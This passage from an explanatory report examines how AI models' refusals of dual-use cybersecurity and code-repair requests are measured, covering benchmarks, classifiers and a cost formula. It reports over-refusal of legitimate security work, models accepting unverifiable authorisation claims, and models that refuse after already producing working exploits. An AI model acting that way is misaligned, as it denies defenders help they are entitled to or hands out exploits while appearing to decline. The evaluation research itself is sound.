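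Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same refusal quality, scoring 0.554 and 0.555. Sol refused every risky request, while Opus answered more of both the risky and the harmless requests and completed 21.6% of the risky ones whose results the researchers could check. A company choosing between them would need to see how often each model answers risky requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, as well as the combined score.

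*CyberDualEval* includes no repair tasks, so it doesn't cover the most common kind of maintenance request. It also counts a fallback to a weaker model as a refusal, so it can overstate both how much help users lose when a request is blocked and how much protection the block gives.

### What the companies' own tests report

Anthropic tests its models as coding agents on malicious, dual-use and benign tasks. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models and continued to help with dual-use and benign security work. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A test of openly malicious tasks could easily miss that weakness.

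One error rate is not enough to measure calibration, because a model can get better at refusing malicious requests while wrongly refusing more legitimate ones. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, according to a system card that Anthropic published in June.

Anthropic tests Fable 5.1's classifiers separately. The classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in one test, so that test can no longer measure improvement. To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled real security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did. These sessions are a better sample than benchmark prompts because they reflect what people actually ask, but they would miss defenders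 who had already stopped using Claude because of its refusals.

The results of outside tests can also depend on the tester's account. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher with an unflagged account would therefore measure only the model's more permissive behavior, and a defender flagged by mistake would face more refusals than published tests of ordinary accounts suggest.

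### What a sound evaluation would contain

No published test covers everything that matters for maintenance requests, but existing work provides most of the pieces.

A good test would use pairs of requests that differ in only one respect. Some pairs would change only the wording, as *Beyond Refusal* did with its Java repairs. A model should find the same flaws whether a developer asks it to "fix this code" or to review the code for security problems. Other pairs would change only the purpose, as in *OpenSafeIntent*, and the answers to these should often differ. For example, a maintenance pair could place the same file-handling bug in a backup program and in ransomware.

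*CyberDualEval* added a short explanation to 50 of its tasks. When the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment, Opus 5.5 answered 37.0% of safe requests, down from 53.4%. The same claim made GPT-5.6 Terra more permissive, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. Smaller changes than these may be due to chance, so researchers should send each version of a task to the model several times.

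The test also needs sequences of requests. Only one of Young and Moody's thirteen sets, MOCHA, specialises in attacks spread over a conversation, and DecompBench shows how much a single-request test can miss. Sequences also let researchers record when a model first raises concerns, which a test that records only the final refusal would miss. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models, for example by asking what something is for before starting work.

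Researchers should grade what the user receives, because whether a model refuses or accepts a request doesn't reliably show what it produced. In *CyberDualEval*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes refused after doing the work, leaving behind 12 working demonstrations or exploits. In one part of JAWS-Bench, agents accepted 61% of attack requests, but only 27% of the requests led to code that ran from start to finish. For legitimate work, Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests than Opus 4.8 but succeeded on 78.1% of those it answered, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. A test of repairs would need to check that the patched program still works and that the flaw is gone.

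To grade uplift, researchers could use ratings like those in *CyberDualEval*. The paper tested its ratings by giving two open-weight models a working demonstration of a flaw and asking for a full exploit. With a level 4 demonstration, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without one. With a level 3 demonstration, it succeeded on 17 of 24, up from 14, a difference small enough to be chance. The MiMo model improved from 11 to 18 on the same 24 tasks. The ratings do seem to measure real uplift, though the evidence is stronger at level 4 than at level 3.

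The results also have to reflect how rare attackers are. In *CyberDualEval*, 703 of the 1,290 requests are risky, far more than any company is likely to see. This doesn't distort the two error rates, because the researchers calculate each one separately, but it matters when someone combines them. Refusal quality is simply *R* − *F*, the share of malicious requests refused minus the share of legitimate ones refused. The average cost of a model's errors per request is

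$$r\,(1-R)\,H + (1-r)\,F\,C$$

where, as before, *r* is the malicious share of requests, *H* the harm from answering one and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusal quality always ranks models in the same order as this cost only if *rH* equals (1 − *r*)*C*. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, that means *H* must be 999 times *C*. For ordinary bugs *H* is much smaller than that, so Opus 4.8 would be a better choice than GPT-5.6 Sol despite their equal scores. For severe attacks *H* may be much larger, and Sol would be better.

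People also need to check the labels that automated judges assign. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* marked 61–70% of responses to harmless, unencoded prompts as successful jailbreaks, because in practice it detected only whether the model had answered. A judge like that would count every helpful code fix as a safety failure.

Pairs of experts in *CyberDualEval* gave a demonstration exactly the same rating only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed 82.4% of the time on which side of the line between safe and risky it fell. Tests that verify a security fix would often fall near that line. *CyberDualEval* therefore also publishes its scores with the line drawn at other levels, so that companies more or less cautious than the researchers can see how each model would do under their own policies.
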